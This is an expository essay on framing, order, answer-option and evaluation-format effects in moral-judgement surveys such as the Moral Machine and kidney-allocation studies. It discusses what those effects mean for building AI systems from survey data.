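Demaree-Cotton doubts that these are framing effects either. People know their own character, feelings and abilities, and they know nothing about Jim. They may reasonably think that killing someone would damage them more than it would damage Jim, or that they would be more likely to bungle it. Even if the difference is reasonable, it is still a problem for surveys about driverless cars, because the same person may be a passenger in the morning and a pedestrian in the afternoon, and the car needs one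 rule for both.

In *Your Morals Depend on Language* (2014), Albert Costa and colleagues found that people were more willing to push the man off the footbridge when they read the dilemma in a foreign language than in their own, but found no such difference for the switch dilemma. They explain this by saying that a foreign language stirs less emotion, and that the footbridge case depends more on emotion. The Moral Machine offered ten languages to visitors from all over the world, so some must have answered in a second language. If Costa and colleagues are right, some of the differences between countries could reflect how many people in each country were reading in their own language.

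### What the averages hide

Nearly all these experiments give each wording to a different group. This between-subjects design can show that wording matters, but not how many people would change their answer.

In the disease problem, 72% of people chose the certain programme under one wording and 22% under the other. If the two groups were alike, at least 50% of people would have answered differently with the other wording. The share could be as high as 94% if everyone who chose the certain programme under either wording would have gambled under the other. For a question where support moves from 60% to 40%, the share could be anywhere from 20% to 100%.

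Wording effects can also cancel out when they run in opposite directions. Suppose a survey combined equal numbers of the philosophers and non-philosophers who judged the traveller and the captives. About 28% of the whole sample would say that "you" must shoot, and 31% would say that "Jim" must. The researcher would see almost no effect, even though the wording had shifted one group's answers by 34 points and the other's by 27 points in the opposite direction.

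A within-subject design, which gives both wordings to the same people, avoids this problem. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, used one to study four types of moral framing and concluded that their results strengthen the case against the reliability of some moral judgements. The meta-analysis from the same year, which Walter Sinnott-Armstrong also co-wrote, counted 86 articles that compared separate groups and 19 with within-subject designs, so the paper slightly overstates when it says that all earlier studies of moral framing had compared separate groups.

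The pooled effect in the within-subject studies, where each person saw both wordings, was *d* = 0.67. McDonald and colleagues warn against comparing this with the 0.50 from separate groups, because the two calculations divide by different kinds of spread. The pooled effect is also an average, so we would need to count individual changes to know whether many people changed their answers a little or a few changed them a lot.

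A count of how many people switch sides when the wording changes needs a baseline. When Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong repeated the same dilemmas after a week, about one judgement in seven switched sides. If a quarter of people switched after a change of wording, more than half of those switches might have happened anyway. The count could also be too low, because people who see both versions close together may notice that they are equivalent and make their answers match. A good test would put some time between the versions and give a comparison group the same wording twice.

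### Do framing effects make moral intuitions unreliable?

Philosophers care about these experiments because of a view called moral intuitionism, which holds that some moral beliefs are justified without any argument behind them. Sinnott-Armstrong attacked this view in 2008. Demaree-Cotton sets out his argument in five steps:

1. If we form moral intuitions in circumstances where they are unreliable, and we ought to know this, then they are not justified without support from other beliefs.
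2. If framing affects moral intuitions, they are not reliable in those circumstances.
3. Framing affects moral intuitions in many circumstances.
4. We ought to know that it does.
5. So our moral intuitions in those circumstances are not justified without support from other beliefs.

The second step relies on the idea that if a person would call an act wrong under one wording and right under another, at least one verdict is mistaken, even if we can't tell which. The conclusion is that a bare intuition isn't enough to justify a moral belief, not that all moral beliefs are unjustified.

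Demaree-Cotton accepts the first step but objects to the second. Few philosophers think a justified belief must come from a perfectly reliable process, since by that standard we could hardly trust our eyes. She argues that justification depends on how likely it is that the wording decided the answer, which she tries to estimate from published experiments. If 90% of people call an act right under one wording and 20% under another, she infers that 70% would have answered differently under the other wording and 30% would not. Across the experiments that found an effect, an average of about 80% would have given the same answer under either wording. Sinnott-Armstrong had suggested that a 45% chance of error is too high for a justified belief, and the remaining 20% is well below that.

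Her objection to the second step is good, but the 80% figure supports it less well than she thinks. McDonald and colleagues point out that a difference between two groups can't be used to work out how likely any one person's judgement is to depend on the wording. Her calculation works only if changing the wording never moves anyone against the general trend. Otherwise, 80% is the highest possible share of unchanged answers, and the real share could be much lower.

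The figure is also weak evidence about wording, because most of her experiments varied the order of the cases. Only four of the effects in her average came from a change of wording, and each was a switch between "you" and a named person. Her method gives an average of about 72% of judgements unchanged for those four, and she doubts that they count as framing at all. She left out the best-known studies comparing "lives saved" with "lives lost" because they asked people what to do or what they preferred.

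Her case is stronger for ordinary moral beliefs. Research outside ethics has found that framing has less influence on strongly held attitudes and on questions that involve people personally. Trolley problems are strange and deliberately hard, so people probably hold weaker views about them than about cruelty to a child. However, AI ethics researchers often ask people about unfamiliar cases with good reasons on both sides, such as which of two strangers should get a kidney.

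Real questions may also contain several frames at once. If each of three frames had an independent 20% chance of deciding the answer, there would be a 49% chance that at least one of them did. Demaree-Cotton raised this worry herself and said nobody had studied how frames combine. Seven years later, McDonald and colleagues still listed how frames combine as an open question.

Both sides agree that there is no exact line between reliable and unreliable. McDonald and colleagues argue that where to draw it should depend on how serious a mistake would be. The philosopher Joshua May had argued that framing affects only a minority of moral judgements, and only slightly. In an earlier commentary, *Do framing effects debunk moral beliefs?*, McDonald, Yin and colleagues (2019) dispute his estimates and say that framing would cause trouble even if he were right. Andow (2016), in *Reliable but not home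 free?*, adds that framing can change how strongly people hold a view without changing the view itself. That matters for any survey that uses a rating scale, because a shift from "strongly agree" to "slightly agree" changes the data even though nobody has switched sides.

Builders could consult experts instead, but experts are also susceptible to framing. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) tested professional philosophers and found that even those with expertise on the issues they were asked about were no less susceptible. Work by Alex Wiegmann and Joachim Horvath is slightly more encouraging. According to *Framing Effects*, a set of university lecture notes on moral psychology, the philosophers they tested were still susceptible to the disease framing but may have been less susceptible than other people to four other effects. One of these was the effect of describing outcomes as people saved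 or people killed. A guest post on Daily Nous, *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, describes the case they used for it, in which a man can lure a shark away from five swimmers and towards a fisherman.

The lecture notes also discuss whether framing effects show anything special about morality, since irrelevant details sway people's judgements of distance too, and nobody concludes that we can't know how far away a table is. But we can check a distance with a tape measure, which we can't do for a moral judgement. Kahneman, quoted in the notes, takes the much more radical view that "our moral intuitions are about descriptions, not about substance". According to the notes, there isn't enough evidence to accept or reject this view.

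### Do different words carry different information?

The argument depends on the two wordings being equivalent. In *The Psychology of Framing*, Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) think they usually aren't. On their account, a speaker has to put a message in some form and listeners draw conclusions from that choice, so framing effects are a sensible response to messages that communicate different information.

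In the disease problem, people may choose differently because the wording leads them to expect different outcomes. The description of Program A covers only 200 of the 600 people, so a reader could take it to mean that at least 200 will be saved. Program C could likewise mean that at least 400 will die. Programs B and D describe the same gamble, which covers all 600 people and saves 200 on average. Anyone who reads the descriptions this way has good reason to prefer A to the gamble and the gamble to C, which is the pattern Tversky and Kahneman found.

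If this explanation is right, the effect should shrink when the question includes the missing information, for example by stating that 200 people will be saved and 400 will die. *The (un)reliability of moral judgments* cites a 1995 study by Kühberger in which framing effects outside ethics disappeared once the problems were described more fully. It also cites a 1997 study by Kuhn in which wordings that seemed equivalent led people to estimate different probabilities.

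The explanation works less well for the trolley problem. Demaree-Cotton notes that people in one such experiment knew under either wording that five would live and one would die, yet they were more willing to pull the lever when the question described it as saving the five than as killing the one. Flusberg and colleagues could answer that "kill" suggests the speaker disapproves, but the speaker's opinion doesn't change the facts that should decide the case.

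McDonald and colleagues reply that the point needs checking case by case and doesn't change the size of the effects they measured. It does change what those effects mean. Someone who reads "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200" is reasoning well about a slightly different problem, so the answers to the two wordings don't contradict each other and the second step of Sinnott-Armstrong's argument doesn't apply.

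That means the respondent isn't being inconsistent, but the survey is still an unreliable guide for an AI system. A system that allocates kidneys or steers a car will apply the answers to cases that nobody has described in the survey's words. If people chose A because they thought more than 200 might live, their choice doesn't show what they would want when exactly 200 will. If they chose it because the wording seemed to recommend it, they were only repeating the survey author's opinion.

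## How does the order of questions change the answer?

People can answer even neutrally worded questions differently when the order changes. In the standard experiment, one group judges dilemma A before dilemma B, and another group judges them in reverse order. Everyone answers the first dilemma before seeing the second. Researchers then compare the two groups' answers to each dilemma. Both groups read the same text, so apart from chance, any difference must come from what one group had just read and judged.

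### The switch and the footbridge

The order of the two best-known trolley cases changes answers to the switch case but barely affects answers to the footbridge case. In a 2008 experiment by Lanteri, Chelini and Rizzello, half of the 62 participants read the switch case first, and 94% of them approved of turning the trolley. Approval was 78% among those who had just judged the footbridge case. The share who accepted the push in the footbridge case was 46% in one order and 48% in the other.

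Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel (2012), in *Order Effects in Moral Judgments*, found the same pattern in data that Petrinovich and O'Neill had published in 1996. In the first of two experiments, 59 people rated three dilemmas from −5 (strongly disagree with acting) to +5 (strongly agree). One was the switch case. In the other two, a doctor could save five dying people by a brain scan that would kill a healthy person, or by cutting up a healthy person for organs. Average agreement with diverting the trolley was 2.9 when that case came first and 1.5 when it came last, while the ratings of the two medical cases barely changed. In the second experiment, which was the same size and used three trolley cases, the switch rating again changed with the order but the footbridge rating did not. Converted to *d*, the measure used for framing effects above, the change in the switch rating was about 0.55 in the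 first experiment and 0.76 in the second.

Petrinovich and O'Neill's own test of the first experiment had found no significant effect, and it is easy to see patterns in old results. So Wiegmann and colleagues ran a new experiment with 50 participants at the University of Göttingen. In each of its five cases, a railway employee called Karl could save three workers by causing one other person's death. The cases went in small steps from pushing someone off a bridge to diverting the train. Half the participants started with the push and half with the diversion. Another 100 students judged one case each, to show how people judge a case when they haven't seen another first. Ratings ran from 1 (Karl should not act at all) to 6 (he absolutely should), with a midpoint of 3.5.

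| What Karl could do | Judged alone | Sequence starting with the switch | Sequence starting with the footbridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push a large person off a bridge | 1.95 | 2.16 | 2.16 |
| Drop a person through a trap door | 3.40 | 3.24 | 2.12 |
| Redirect a train with a person inside | 4.15 | 3.84 | 2.52 |
| Redirect an empty train, which runs over a person | 4.40 | 3.84 | 2.52 |
| Divert the runaway train towards one person | 4.45 | 4.08 | 2.68 |

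People who started with the switch case gave ratings fairly close to those of people who saw only one case. Starting with the footbridge case lowered the ratings of all the later cases by more than a point. About seven in ten people approved of diverting the train when they judged it first, while about seven in ten disapproved when they judged it last (*d* = 0.95). Wiegmann and colleagues suspect that the effect was unusually strong because each case was so similar to the one before, but they did not test this. A Moral Machine session also consisted of 13 similar accidents in a row.

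Of the 25 people who started with the footbridge, 20 opposed the push, and only three of those 20 later approved of using the switch. Of the 17 who started with the switch and approved of using it, 11 later opposed the push. So most people kept an initial "no" but not an initial "yes". *The (un)reliability of moral judgments* compares this to a ratchet, since people seem willing to make later judgements stricter but not more lenient.

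In the trolley problem, question order mostly changes judgements of flipping the switch, but it can also slightly change judgements of pushing someone. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, surveyed 1,418 people with graduate degrees, who rated actions from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). Flipping the switch scored 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came after pushing someone (*d* = 0.62). Pushing someone scored 5.5 when it came first and 5.2 when it came after the switch, so people became slightly more lenient (*d* = 0.18). A study of 50 people would usually be too small to detect that second shift.

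The 0.62 is also a safer estimate for the switch than the 0.95 from the much smaller Göttingen study. *The (un)reliability of moral judgments* reports signs that journals had published too few weak results on order, though it still treats the effect as real.

### Are philosophers less affected?

Someone who has taught the trolley problem for years might be expected to have a settled view of it. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, tested this with 324 philosophers, 753 academics from other fields and 1,389 people outside universities. They counted how many people gave the switch and the push the same rating. Schwitzgebel (2011) reports these results:

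| Group | Same rating, switch first | Same rating, push first |
|---|---|---|
| People outside universities | 53% | 68% |
| Academics in other fields | 55% | 71% |
| Philosophers | 54% | 73% |
| Philosophers with a PhD and competence in ethics | 50% | 75% |

People who see the push first tend to condemn it and then say that flipping the switch is similarly bad. People who see the switch first tend to accept it, but they "dig in their heels" when they reach the push (Schwitzgebel 2012). Philosophers' answers shifted at least as much as everyone else's. The results were similar for two other pairs of cases: a drunk driver who hits a tree versus one who hits a girl, and taking a drowning person's life vest versus failing to offer your own.

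The philosopher Regina Rini found this puzzling. She argued that experts should remember what they think about a familiar case, just as Peter Singer would not need to work out again whether we should help the distant poor. Perhaps the philosophers in the study had never formed a view, or knew that their views were unstable and did not rely on them.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman designed the 2015 study partly to answer her. The participants included 497 philosophers. The researchers told half the participants to reflect, to think of arguments on both sides and to consider how they would respond to other versions of the case. They also made this half wait at least 15 seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long as the others, with a median of 98 seconds on the first case compared with 49, but the order of the cases affected their answers just as much. The instructions made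 people less likely to rate the two cases equally (39% did, compared with 54% of the others), whichever case they saw first.

Philosophers were as susceptible to order effects as other academics, and the study was large enough to detect even a small advantage. Philosophers who said they knew the cases, had expertise on them or already held a stable opinion about them were affected no less than other philosophers. Among professors specialising in ethics, 26% rated the two cases equally when the switch case came first and 56% when it came second. For the remaining philosophers, the figures were 42% and 52%. The specialists' larger shift could be chance, since there were only 99 of them. According to a guest post on Daily Nous, later studies have confirmed the findings about philosophers.

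In a comment on a post by Schwitzgebel (2015), Rini replies that people dislike admitting that their professional opinions are unstable, so those who claimed stable views may not have had them. She is probably right. If so, survey designers can't identify people whose answers depend on question order by asking whether their views are settled. Rini also points out that many philosophers may not have shifted at all. Schwitzgebel agrees and guesses that people who have published several articles on trolley problems would not, but nobody has tested them.

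The 2012 finding that order affects whether philosophers accept a general principle looks weaker now. After judging the cases, philosophers said whether they accepted the doctrine of double effect, the principle that using a person's death as a means of saving others is worse than causing it as a side effect. Of those who had seen the switch first, 62% accepted it, compared with 46% of those who had seen the push first. In 2015 the figures were nearly the same, at 59% and 62%. Schwitzgebel and Cushman note that only 66 philosophers in the new study answered under conditions close to the original ones, so they can't rule the effect out. For now there is good evidence that order changes verdicts on cases, but only mixed evidence that it changes the general principles people accept.

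### Why does the earlier case matter?

People may want their answers to be consistent. The simplest version of this explanation predicts that answers to the second case will move towards answers to the first, by about the same amount in either order. That is roughly what happened when Schwitzgebel and Cushman gave the same people two problems of the "200 will be saved" type, one about a disease and one about a nuclear accident. One problem described the outcomes as people saved and the other as people dying. Whichever wording came second, answers to it moved towards those usually given to the other wording.

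In the trolley cases, the order of questions changes judgements of the switch far more than judgements of the footbridge, which a simple wish to stand by the first answer doesn't explain. Schwitzgebel explains it by saying that people hold a firmer view about pushing someone than about flipping a switch, so they change the weaker view to fit. An experiment in *On the Robustness of Intuitions in the two best-known Trolley Dilemmas* (Wiegmann, Lippold and Grigull, 2013) supports him. The researchers let 131 people revise their first answer after judging the second case. On a six-point scale, people who started with the switch lowered their rating of it from 4.45 to 3.88 after judging the footbridge. People who started with the footbridge barely changed their rating of it, from 2.40 to 2.44. Many of those who started with the switch changed their answer to fit the case they judged later, which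 they would not have done if they mainly wanted to stand by their first answer.

The second explanation is that the first case brings a principle to mind. Someone who rejects the push may think "you must not kill an innocent person" and then apply this to the switch, where diverting the trolley also kills someone. If so, a reminder of the principle should have the same effect as the footbridge case. Wiegmann, Lippold and Grigull tested this by having people read a story about soldiers whose orders rested on the principle "Do not kill" or "Save lives" and write about what it meant to them. Neither story changed ratings of the switch or the footbridge, in one sample of 341 people or another of 172.

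Wiegmann and Okan (2012), in *Order Effects in Moral Judgment*, tried the idea in the other direction. They made students justify their answer to the switch case before going on, and in another experiment they began with a case where Karl could save either three people or one. Both should have made people think about saving the greater number and so approve more of the later cases, but neither had any effect. Wiegmann and Okan also changed the footbridge case so that pushing the man would save nobody. If the push works by reminding people not to kill, this version should work at least as well. Yet people who read it rated the switch 4.26 on average, close to the 4.40 from people who judged the switch alone. The ordinary version, where the push saves three, lowered the rating clearly. A narrower principle, such as "don't sacrifice one person to save several", could still explain this. (Wiegmann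 and Okan tested emotion as well, with upsetting stories about incest and a neglected baby, and those had no effect on the switch either.)

The most charitable explanation is that people learn something from the first case and reasonably use it in the second. Horne and Livengood, in *Ordering effects, updating effects, and the specter of global skepticism* (2017), call this an "updating effect" and distinguish it from a true order effect. Seeing the footbridge case first, for example, might make someone notice that turning the trolley also kills an innocent person. If this explanation is right, both groups should agree once everyone has seen both cases, and order should have little or no effect on people who already know them.

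Neither prediction fits well. Tania Lombrozo let people read both dilemmas before judging either one, and they still rated the switch as more permissible when it came first. In the revision experiment, both groups had judged both cases by the end, but those who started with the switch still rated it 3.88, while the others rated it 3.02. Revision closed only about 40% of the original gap. Learning might account for that part, and the rest could come from reluctance to change an answer already given, which would be another kind of consistency. The philosophers shifted as much as anyone, although they had little to learn from a case they had known for years.

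So the evidence favours the explanation that people want to treat similar cases alike, and adjust the judgement they hold less firmly towards the other. But this reasoning may be circular, because the main evidence that people hold a firm view about the footbridge is that their answers don't change. A better test would measure how sure each person is about each case beforehand, then check whether the less certain answer shifts.

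Horne and Livengood also doubt that judging a pair of dilemmas has a lasting effect on what philosophers believe. Schwitzgebel agrees, and says the worry is that opinions move one way on one occasion and another way on the next. Even a brief effect matters for a survey, because researchers record the answer a person gives at that moment and may build it into a system that runs for years.

### What does randomising the order achieve?

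Survey designers usually deal with order effects by randomising the order of the questions. Suppose 70% of people approve of an action when they judge it first, and 50% approve when they judge it after another case. If the researchers give each order to half the sample, they will report 60% approval. Randomising keeps the result from depending entirely on one order, and it prevents a false comparison between two actions when one always comes later in the survey.

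The 60% still depends on the survey's design. If three quarters of the sample had judged the action first, the figure would be 65%. If the researchers had left out the other case, it would be 70%. Using a different second case might have produced another figure.

The gap between 70% and 50% means that at least 20% of people would answer differently in the other order, but nobody can tell from the data which people. This matters most for programs like the one by Noothigattu and colleagues, which learn a separate model of each visitor. Each visitor saw the accidents in only one order, so any effect of that order goes into the visitor's model, and the program can't distinguish it from a real preference.

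For the group as a whole, the researchers can avoid the effect of question order by using only the answers of people who judged the action first. Their 70% is a fair estimate of what people say with no earlier case in mind. But this method needs a large sample when a survey has many questions. In the kidney survey by Freedman and colleagues, 289 people judged 28 pairs in random order, so each pair came first for only about ten people.

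Averaging the results from both orders doesn't necessarily show what people really think. It would if the two orders pushed answers equally far in opposite directions, because the errors would cancel. In the Göttingen experiment they didn't cancel. The switch case was rated 4.08 in one order and 2.68 in the other, both below the 4.45 given by people who judged it alone. The average of the two orders is 3.38, just on the disapproving side of the midpoint. A researcher who randomised the order and published only that average would report mild disapproval of an action that most people approve of when they consider it by itself.

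The answer from people who saw one case alone still isn't necessarily correct. The 50% deserves more weight than the 70% if the earlier case helped people notice something important, but the 70% is the better guide if the earlier case only put them in a mood to condemn. Randomising the order doesn't show which of these happened, and reporting only the 60% average hides the disagreement.

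## What happens when the answer options or the kind of task change?

A survey's designer also decides which answers people can give. The Moral Machine did not offer the option of treating both groups alike, and the psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray suspected that this omission had produced some of its best-known results.

### Adding an option to treat people equally

Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, divided 2,352 people from the United States and Britain into two groups. The first group had to choose between two options. On gender, for example, they said whether a driverless car should kill men to save women or kill women to save men. The second group could also choose to treat the lives of men and women equally. In the first group, 87.7% saved the women, while 97.9% of the second group chose equal treatment.

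Gender was one of eight questions. About 80% of people wanted the car to treat children and elderly people equally, and equal treatment was the most common answer to every question except whether to save more lives or fewer.

The third option might have been popular because it didn't mention killing. In a second study, 843 Americans could say instead that the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. For gender, 92.6% still chose this option, as did 88.8% for fitness and 84.7% for social status. But 53.1% now wanted the car to spare people who obeyed the law over people who broke it.

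In a third study, 993 Americans chose which of two cars should be allowed on the road. The first car's decisions depended only on the situation, such as how many people were in danger and whether the car would have to act to kill them. The second car's decisions also depended on personal traits such as age, gender and status. Of the respondents, 89.9% chose the first car.

The two results on gender are compatible, because someone who thinks cars should ignore gender, but would save the women if the car had to favour one gender, would give both answers. A forced choice leaves out this person's preferred answer and records their second choice. It also doesn't show how much they care. The Moral Machine found only a weak preference for women, but when two groups differ only in gender, even a slight preference is enough to decide the answer.

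Bigman and Gray ask what would have happened if the Moral Machine had made visitors choose between black and white people. The totals might have shown a racial bias, but that wouldn't mean people want to share the road with racist cars. They think the same reasoning applies to sex, age and class.

### The reply from the Moral Machine team

Awad and colleagues object that the new option was worded too attractively. The first two options said that the car would kill someone, while the third spoke only of treating lives equally. An equally accurate third option would have been that the car should "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". They point out that the second study, with its less flattering wording, drew 16 to 27 percentage points fewer answers for equality on half of the questions. (The printed reply garbles this into a fall "by 16 percentage points to 27%", but the manuscript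 is clear.)

The objection is fair, but wording explains only part of the result. Large majorities still wanted the car to ignore gender, fitness and status when the option mentioned killing. The fall may also be partly due to a change in participants. The first study used samples that roughly matched the British and American populations, while the second used American workers on Mechanical Turk.

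Awad and colleagues also argue that visitors who wanted cars to ignore age could have ignored it themselves. The two outcomes of every accident differed in at least two ways, so these visitors could have decided by something else, such as whether the car would have to swerve. If millions of them had done so, the preference for the young would have disappeared. But that is a lot to expect of someone clicking through 13 accidents. A person can also want cars to ignore age and still use it to break a tie when a website requires an answer.

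Awad and colleagues' best evidence comes from a part of the Moral Machine that they had not previously published. After judging the 13 accidents, visitors who agreed to help the researchers understand their decisions saw nine sliders, one for each feature. The age slider ran from a baby to an elderly person, and the middle meant treating them equally. The 585,531 users' slider settings clearly favoured saving humans, more lives, the young and people who crossed legally, as the original choices had. There was a clear mismatch only on social status, where people's choices had favoured high-status characters but the most common slider setting was equality.

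The website started each slider at a rough estimate of the user's preference, based on the choices they had just made, rather than in the middle. More than 99% of users moved at least one slider, but the number who moved a particular slider ranged from 190,862 to 581,496. About two thirds of users left the least-moved slider where the website had put it.

Awad and colleagues checked for this by looking only at people who had moved the slider, and they found the same pattern. That helps, but people who move a slider may still leave it closer to its starting point than they would have if the scale had been empty. These users had also volunteered to answer extra questions, and they may have wanted to be consistent with the 13 choices they had just made.

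The sliders also support Bigman and Gray more than the reply suggests. The most common setting was equality for gender and fitness as well as for status. Awad and colleagues count gender and fitness as matches because the original preferences were weak, but Bigman and Gray's participants wanted equal treatment on these features. The two sides are also close on obeying the law once the option mentions killing. The main remaining disagreement is about age. About 80% of people in the first study chose equality, while the slider settings leaned towards the young.

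Part of that gap could come from the answer formats. A person who thinks age should count a little can move the slider slightly towards the baby. With only three options, the same person may find "treat equally" closer to their view than "kill elderly people". If so, both results are accurate, and a carmaker would need to ask how much age should count to find out whether people think it should count at all.

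Even if a clear majority chose equality, a carmaker would still not know what the car should do. If the car must hit either a child or an elderly person, it could ignore age by staying on course, following traffic law or picking at random. Bigman and Gray's third study suggests that people would accept a rule based on the situation, but the study offered them only two cars.

### When people would rather not decide

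Some people want equal treatment, which is a moral view. Others have no view on a case, or have one but don't want to be responsible for acting on it. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) showed people 15 pairs of patients who needed the same kidney. Sixty people had to choose a patient. Another 62 could also say that a coin flip should decide, and did so in 275 of their 930 answers (about 30%).

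A builder who allows this answer has to decide how to count it. The obvious ways are to drop the coin flips, or to count each as half a vote for each patient. Neither gives the same result as the forced choice:

| How the researchers asked and counted | Share for the more popular patient |
|---|---|
| Forced choice | 83% |
| Coin flip allowed, then dropped | 89% |
| Coin flip allowed, then split evenly | 77% |

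Assuming the two groups were otherwise alike, people who would have preferred a coin flip chose the more popular patient about 71% of the time when they had to choose. Random choices would have given 50%. Many of them therefore seem to lean towards one patient but hesitate to act on it, and a forced choice counts that leaning as much as a firm preference.

Letting people say they are undecided can change which option wins. In an invented example from McElfresh and colleagues, 16 people must choose between X and Y, and X wins by 10 votes to 6. When the same survey allows indecision, X gets 4 votes, Y gets 5 and 7 people are undecided. Y now leads, whether we drop the undecided votes or split them evenly. The people with firm opinions slightly favour Y, while most of the others lean towards X. A forced choice counts leanings and firm opinions equally, without anyone noticing that this is itself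 a moral decision.

McElfresh and colleagues review several reasons for indecision. The two options may seem about equally good, or each may be better in some way. Both may be so bad, or so attractive, that people resist choosing. People also sometimes say they don't want to play God.

The researchers turned most of these reasons into formulas. In the simplest, a person is undecided when the patients' total scores *s* are close. Choosing patient *i* over patient *j* has a value of *s*ᵢ − *s*ⱼ, choosing *j* has the opposite value, and staying undecided has a fixed value λ. The chance of staying undecided is

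P(undecided) = *e*^λ / (*e*^λ + *e*^(*s*ᵢ − *s*ⱼ) + *e*^(*s*ⱼ − *s*ᵢ))

The invented patients from the first section have scores of 2.0 and 1.8. If λ is 0.5, the formula predicts that the person will ask for a coin flip 45% of the time, choose patient A 33% of the time and patient B 22%.

A second formula predicts that people will be undecided unless one patient is better in every respect. Its predictions can differ sharply from those of the first. Suppose patient A would gain 30 years of life and has no dependents, while patient B would gain 5 years and has one dependent. With the weights used before, A scores 3.0 and B scores 0.9, so the first formula predicts that the person will choose A 82% of the time. The second predicts much more hesitation, because B has a dependent and A does not.

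Builders need to know which formula is right because people's reasons for choosing "flip a coin" call for different responses. If people see the patients as equally deserving, almost any tie-breaker will do. If they can rank the patients but think nobody should choose between them, they want a lottery, and a system that uses their ranking goes against their wishes. A single "flip a coin" button doesn't distinguish these two groups, so a survey would have to ask people why they pressed it.

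An extra option can also affect the choice between two others, even if few people choose it. Suppose A would gain 20 years and has no dependents, while B would gain 10 years and has two. We then add C, who would gain 8 years and also has two. C is plainly worse than B, but adding C may make B look better and move votes from A to B. Psychologists call this the attraction effect. *Ethical choice reversals* (2024) finds that the effect varies in ethical decisions, partly because people disagree about how to rank the features involved.

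Language models' answers may also hide indecision. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) asked several models from 2024 and 2025 to choose who should get a kidney. The models rarely expressed indecision, even when they could choose a coin flip. Further training on a small set of human decisions made them express it more often but did not fully reproduce the human pattern.

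In another part of the study, which had no coin-flip option, people went against the majority in 17% of their answers, compared with between 0.2% and 6% for the models. This comparison is less fair than the first because the human figure comes from many people who disagree with one another, while each model answered the same questions 60 times. One person who answered them 60 times would probably also give more consistent answers than a group.

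### Judging cases together or apart

Researchers can ask people to judge two cases side by side (joint evaluation) or each on its own (separate evaluation). Barak-Corren, Tsay and colleagues (2017) compared these methods in *If You're Going to Do Wrong, at Least Do It Right*, using two versions of the trolley problem. In the "divert" version, flipping a switch sends a runaway railway car onto a side track, where it kills one worker instead of three. In the "drop" version, flipping a switch opens a trap door and drops a large man in front of the car, which kills him but saves five workers.

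Some of the 300 people saw only one of the two versions and said what they would do. The rest saw both accidents happening at the same moment, with time to flip at most one switch. The last column shows how many people would die in this combined accident.

| Choice | Seen alone | Seen together | Deaths when seen together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop one man to save five | 41% | 45% | 4 |
| Divert the car to save three | 75.5% | 18% | 6 |
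| Flip neither switch | 59% (drop) or 24.5% (divert) | 37% | 8 |

Diverting the car was much more popular than dropping the man when people saw one case, but it was the least popular choice when they saw both. Barak-Corren and colleagues explain this through the principles people can put into words. The principle of saving as many lives as possible favours dropping the man, and the principle of never causing harm favours flipping neither switch. Diverting the car is the best choice only under the doctrine of double effect, because the worker's death is a side effect. Earlier research found that few people could state this doctrine when asked to explain their trolley judgements.

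On this account, people can follow an intuition without naming a principle when they judge one case. When they have to compare two, they look for a reason they can defend, so a principle that is hard to state has less influence. Some switch to counting lives and others decide to do no harm at all, which is why the comparison didn't make everyone count lives. But many of those who refused to act had a second preference. The researchers repeated the experiment, asking some people what they would do and others what they should do, and then told everyone that their first choice was no longer available. Of the 62 people who had chosen to flip neither switch, 37 now dropped the man and 20 diverted the car.

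The experiment has a weakness, though, because combining the two cases changes the consequences of diverting the car. In the divert case alone, flipping the switch saves everyone except one worker. In the combined accident, anyone who diverts the car also leaves five other people to die whom they could have saved. A person can consistently approve of diverting the car in the first case but not in the second.

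Landy, Lemli and colleagues (2024), in *Moral preference reversals*, avoided this problem by having people rate two unconnected acts. Across six studies with 719 participants, they compared killing one person directly to save many with killing one person indirectly to save a few. People rated the direct killing worse when each of them saw only one kind of act, but rated the indirect killing worse when they saw both on the same page.

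That is a full reversal, but it may be a weak one. The team's poster, *Violations of Procedure Invariance in Moral Judgments of Sacrificial Dilemmas* by Landy, Lemli and colleagues, gives average ratings from 305 people, where a higher number means more morally right. Rated separately, killing directly to save 100 people scored 0.13 and killing indirectly to save five scored 1.32. Rated together, they scored 0.59 and 0.50. Comparing the acts clearly shrank the gap between them, but the remaining difference in this sample, 0.09, is tiny given that individual ratings varied by almost 3 points around the average.

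Numbers are also harder to judge alone. Saving five people seems less good when we learn that another act would save 100. The psychologist Christopher Hsee explained similar reversals in consumer choices this way, and Landy's team used his statistical test. Hsee's explanation and the one about principles could both be right, since comparison could make the number of lives easier to judge and also make people look for a rule. Bartels (2008), in *Principled moral sentiment and the flexibility of moral judgment and decision making*, found a related pattern with policies that would cause some harm to prevent more. People's agreement with moral rules affected whether they approved of causing harm when they judged one policy, but only the total harm affected their approval when they judged causing harm and allowing it side by side.

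Joint evaluation can also make people more consistent. In an experiment reported in *Fallible but improvable* (2026), 1,313 people rated five pairs of morally equivalent cases and could then rate them again. At first, they gave the two cases in a pair different ratings 62% of the time. The gaps between the ratings shrank by 23% on average when people saw the cases on separate screens again, and by 38% when they saw each pair on one screen. But consistency doesn't show which answer is right, since someone who drops the man to save more lives and someone who refuses to touch either switch are both consistent.

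Whether to use joint or separate evaluation depends partly on how people will encounter the system's decisions. A program that allocates kidneys routinely compares patients, so joint evaluation resembles its task. The public will usually hear about a driverless car's crash on its own, in a news report. Separate evaluation may therefore be better for predicting how people will react, even if they would think more carefully when comparing two crashes.

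### Choosing, rating and matching

Researchers can also keep the same two cases and change what people have to do with them. Landy's team used three tasks:

- In a choice task, people say which act is more morally right.
- In a rating task, people rate each act on a scale, and the researchers see which has the higher rating.
- In a matching task, one number is blank, and people fill it in so that the two acts are equally right. For example, how many people would a direct killing have to save to be as right as an indirect killing that saves five?

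Suppose someone writes 30 in the blank. They should then prefer a direct killing that saves 100 people to the indirect killing that saves five, because 100 is more than 30. Procedure invariance requires that they also choose the direct killing in a choice task and rate it higher in a rating task.

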